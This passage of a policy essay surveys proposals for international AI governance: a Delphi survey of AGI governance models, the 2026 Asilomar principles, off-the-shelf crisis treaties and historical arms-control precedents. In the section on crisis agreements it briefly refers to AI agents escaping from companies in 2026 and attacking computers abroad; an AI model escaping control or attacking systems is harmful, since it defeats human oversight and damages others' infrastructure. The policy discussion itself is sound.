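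The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results of a Real-Time Delphi, a survey without separate rounds. Participants could change their answers as often as they liked over about six weeks. At the end of 2023, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. Participants rated the likely effectiveness of five governance models.

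| Model for governing AGI | Share who expected high or very high effectiveness |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and campaigners, with narrow AI systems that carry out the checks | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI that leaves some tasks to existing UN and trade bodies | 47% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and has no owner, like the internet | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% |
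| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and narrower AI | 41% |

The fourth model resembles the American plan of 1946, since an international body would supervise the dangerous equipment wherever it was. The model would also give China the same access as the United States, whereas Baruch's version of the 1946 plan never offered the Soviet Union equal access. This makes it fairer than export controls and much harder for the leading country to accept.

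Under the scheme that the study describes in most detail, a developer would have to prove to its own government that an AGI system was safe before receiving a licence. A UN agency would certify each government's licensing procedure. Software inside the AGI system would report to regulators continuously, and outsiders would carry out unannounced inspections. Governments and the agency could cut off chips or electricity to serious repeat offenders. Participants felt most strongly about an off switch, which 70% rated nine or ten out of ten.

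Glenn, who leads the project, then chaired a panel for former presidents of the General Assembly, whose members included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The panel recommended a special session of the Assembly and an observatory to warn governments about progress towards AGI. It also recommended an international system to certify that AI is secure, a framework convention (a treaty that sets general aims and leaves binding rules to later agreements), and a study of whether a UN agency is feasible. This caution about the agency fits an earlier project document, which called an IAEA-like body easy to understand but probably "too static to manage AGI".

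The study is more useful as a list of options than as evidence of what would work. The five ratings span only ten points, and only one model persuaded even a bare majority. Later publicity refers to 335 participants, although about a third of those who signed in gave no answers. Ben Goertzel, one of the five scenario authors, founded SingularityNET, which the questionnaire used as its example of AGI without an owner. The certification questions also excluded military systems, which rival governments would find hardest to give up.

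The survey is also nearly three years older than the final report. Participants treated the generative AI of 2023 as a narrow tool, and almost half strongly favoured separate rules for AGI. The line between narrow AI and AGI was easier to draw when chatbots mostly answered questions. If governments wait until everyone agrees that a system counts as AGI, they may set up the agency too late.

### Anticipatory arms control

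In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in *Arms Control Today*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that frontier AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can design regulations. A decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the danger from nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Traditional arms control limits weapons that already exist. Shaw, Herzog and Potter instead want governments, AI companies, and weapons and security experts to shape the technology together before early choices become hard to reverse, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma.

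The initiative led by Berke, Herzog and colleagues began in April 2026, when more than 100 experts met at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on precautions in 1975. The organisers published seven principles in June. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI to strengthen the barriers against nuclear and biological weapons, and for people to keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Developers should assess new AI abilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Inspectors may use AI to detect secret weapons programmes, provided they can explain its results and a human remains accountable. The other principles cover arms control, fair sharing of benefits among countries, and protection against disinformation and attacks on nuclear and biological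 sites.

The same organisers propose a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that companies may be the first to notice a new ability, but need weapons specialists to judge whether it matters. This is sensible, because an AI company's staff may see that a model gives good advice on handling a virus without knowing whether that advice removes the main obstacle to a weapon.

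A major funder soon backed the precautions of 1975, but the new principles have no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. The conference's five organisers wrote them, drawing on the discussions, but did not present them as an agreement among the participants. A forum with AI companies as members would need a way to overrule a company whose product was under discussion.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach. AI can greatly increase a country's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. Dodge and Hochberg's worry about national power is a much stronger objection to broad limits that nobody can check than to a rule that humans must authorise any nuclear launch, since no country gains from an accidental nuclear war.

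### Agreements prepared for a crisis

Governments that won't accept limits on AI now could still prepare an agreement for when they will. Chatham House argues for such "off-the-shelf" agreements and sets three conditions for them. Negotiators should settle the main obligations and the method of enforcement in advance, write the agreement in modules so that leaders can choose the parts that fit the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. Governments could also agree on red lines that would trigger emergency steps, such as sharing reports when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon.

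Chatham House's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A draft was ready years before enough governments supported it. They came to support it without a crisis, after they had time to develop substitutes and agree on how much help poorer countries would receive.

Chernobyl is a better precedent. In April 1986 Swedish monitors picked up the fallout before the Soviet Union announced the accident. By the end of September governments had adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to give early notice of such accidents and the other on helping each other afterwards. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which negotiators could start from.

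An international agreement on AI could require a government to notify others within hours if an agent escapes from a company and attacks computers abroad. Diplomats could draft it now, using the escapes of 2026 as test cases. Chatham House suggests that the UN dialogue could host informal talks on this, and that the government institutes that test AI could supply an emergency team. But a draft can't create political will, and it would be little use in a crisis that leaves no time to sign it.

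### Whether states accept limits before a disaster

Governments have sometimes given up a weapon or an activity before it caused a catastrophe.

| Agreement | What countries gave up | What made it easier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases and weapons tests in Antarctica | Little military value; members may inspect each other's stations | It has held |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Missiles on the ground already did the job | No known violation |
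| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | The United States had already decided it could do without them | The Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme; there were no inspectors |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Laser weapons designed to blind people permanently | Armies had hardly begun to use them | It has largely held |

In each case the leading powers gave up something they did not badly want. They value frontier AI more than any of those things, and cheating on an AI agreement would be harder to detect than a base in Antarctica.

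The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone is more encouraging because governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, which were profitable and useful, before anyone could count the people harmed. But scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, and the few large companies that made most of the chemicals expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI also comes from a few large companies, but none of them has a substitute for it to sell.

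The nuclear treaties mostly followed frightening events. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline and banned nuclear tests above ground in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

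In 2026 China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a joint text on military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. The United States is gathering its own partners in Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories aim to secure the supply of chips and minerals. In an executive order of June 2026, the American government asks developers for early access to leading models but rules out any compulsory licence.

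Narrow agreements have done better. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 President Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers. Neither commitment includes inspections. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz also reviews, found that even sharing safety methods takes trust. Each side risks revealing more about its own systems when the technology is more complex.

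A broader limit would face the same problem Baruch did. If a treaty froze each country's share of AI computing power at the level the UN panel reported, the United States would keep five times as much as China, and China would probably refuse. A ceiling on the size of any single training run would most constrain the country closest to it, which for now is the United States. Its leaders would have to fear the next generation of AI more than losing their lead to accept such a ceiling.
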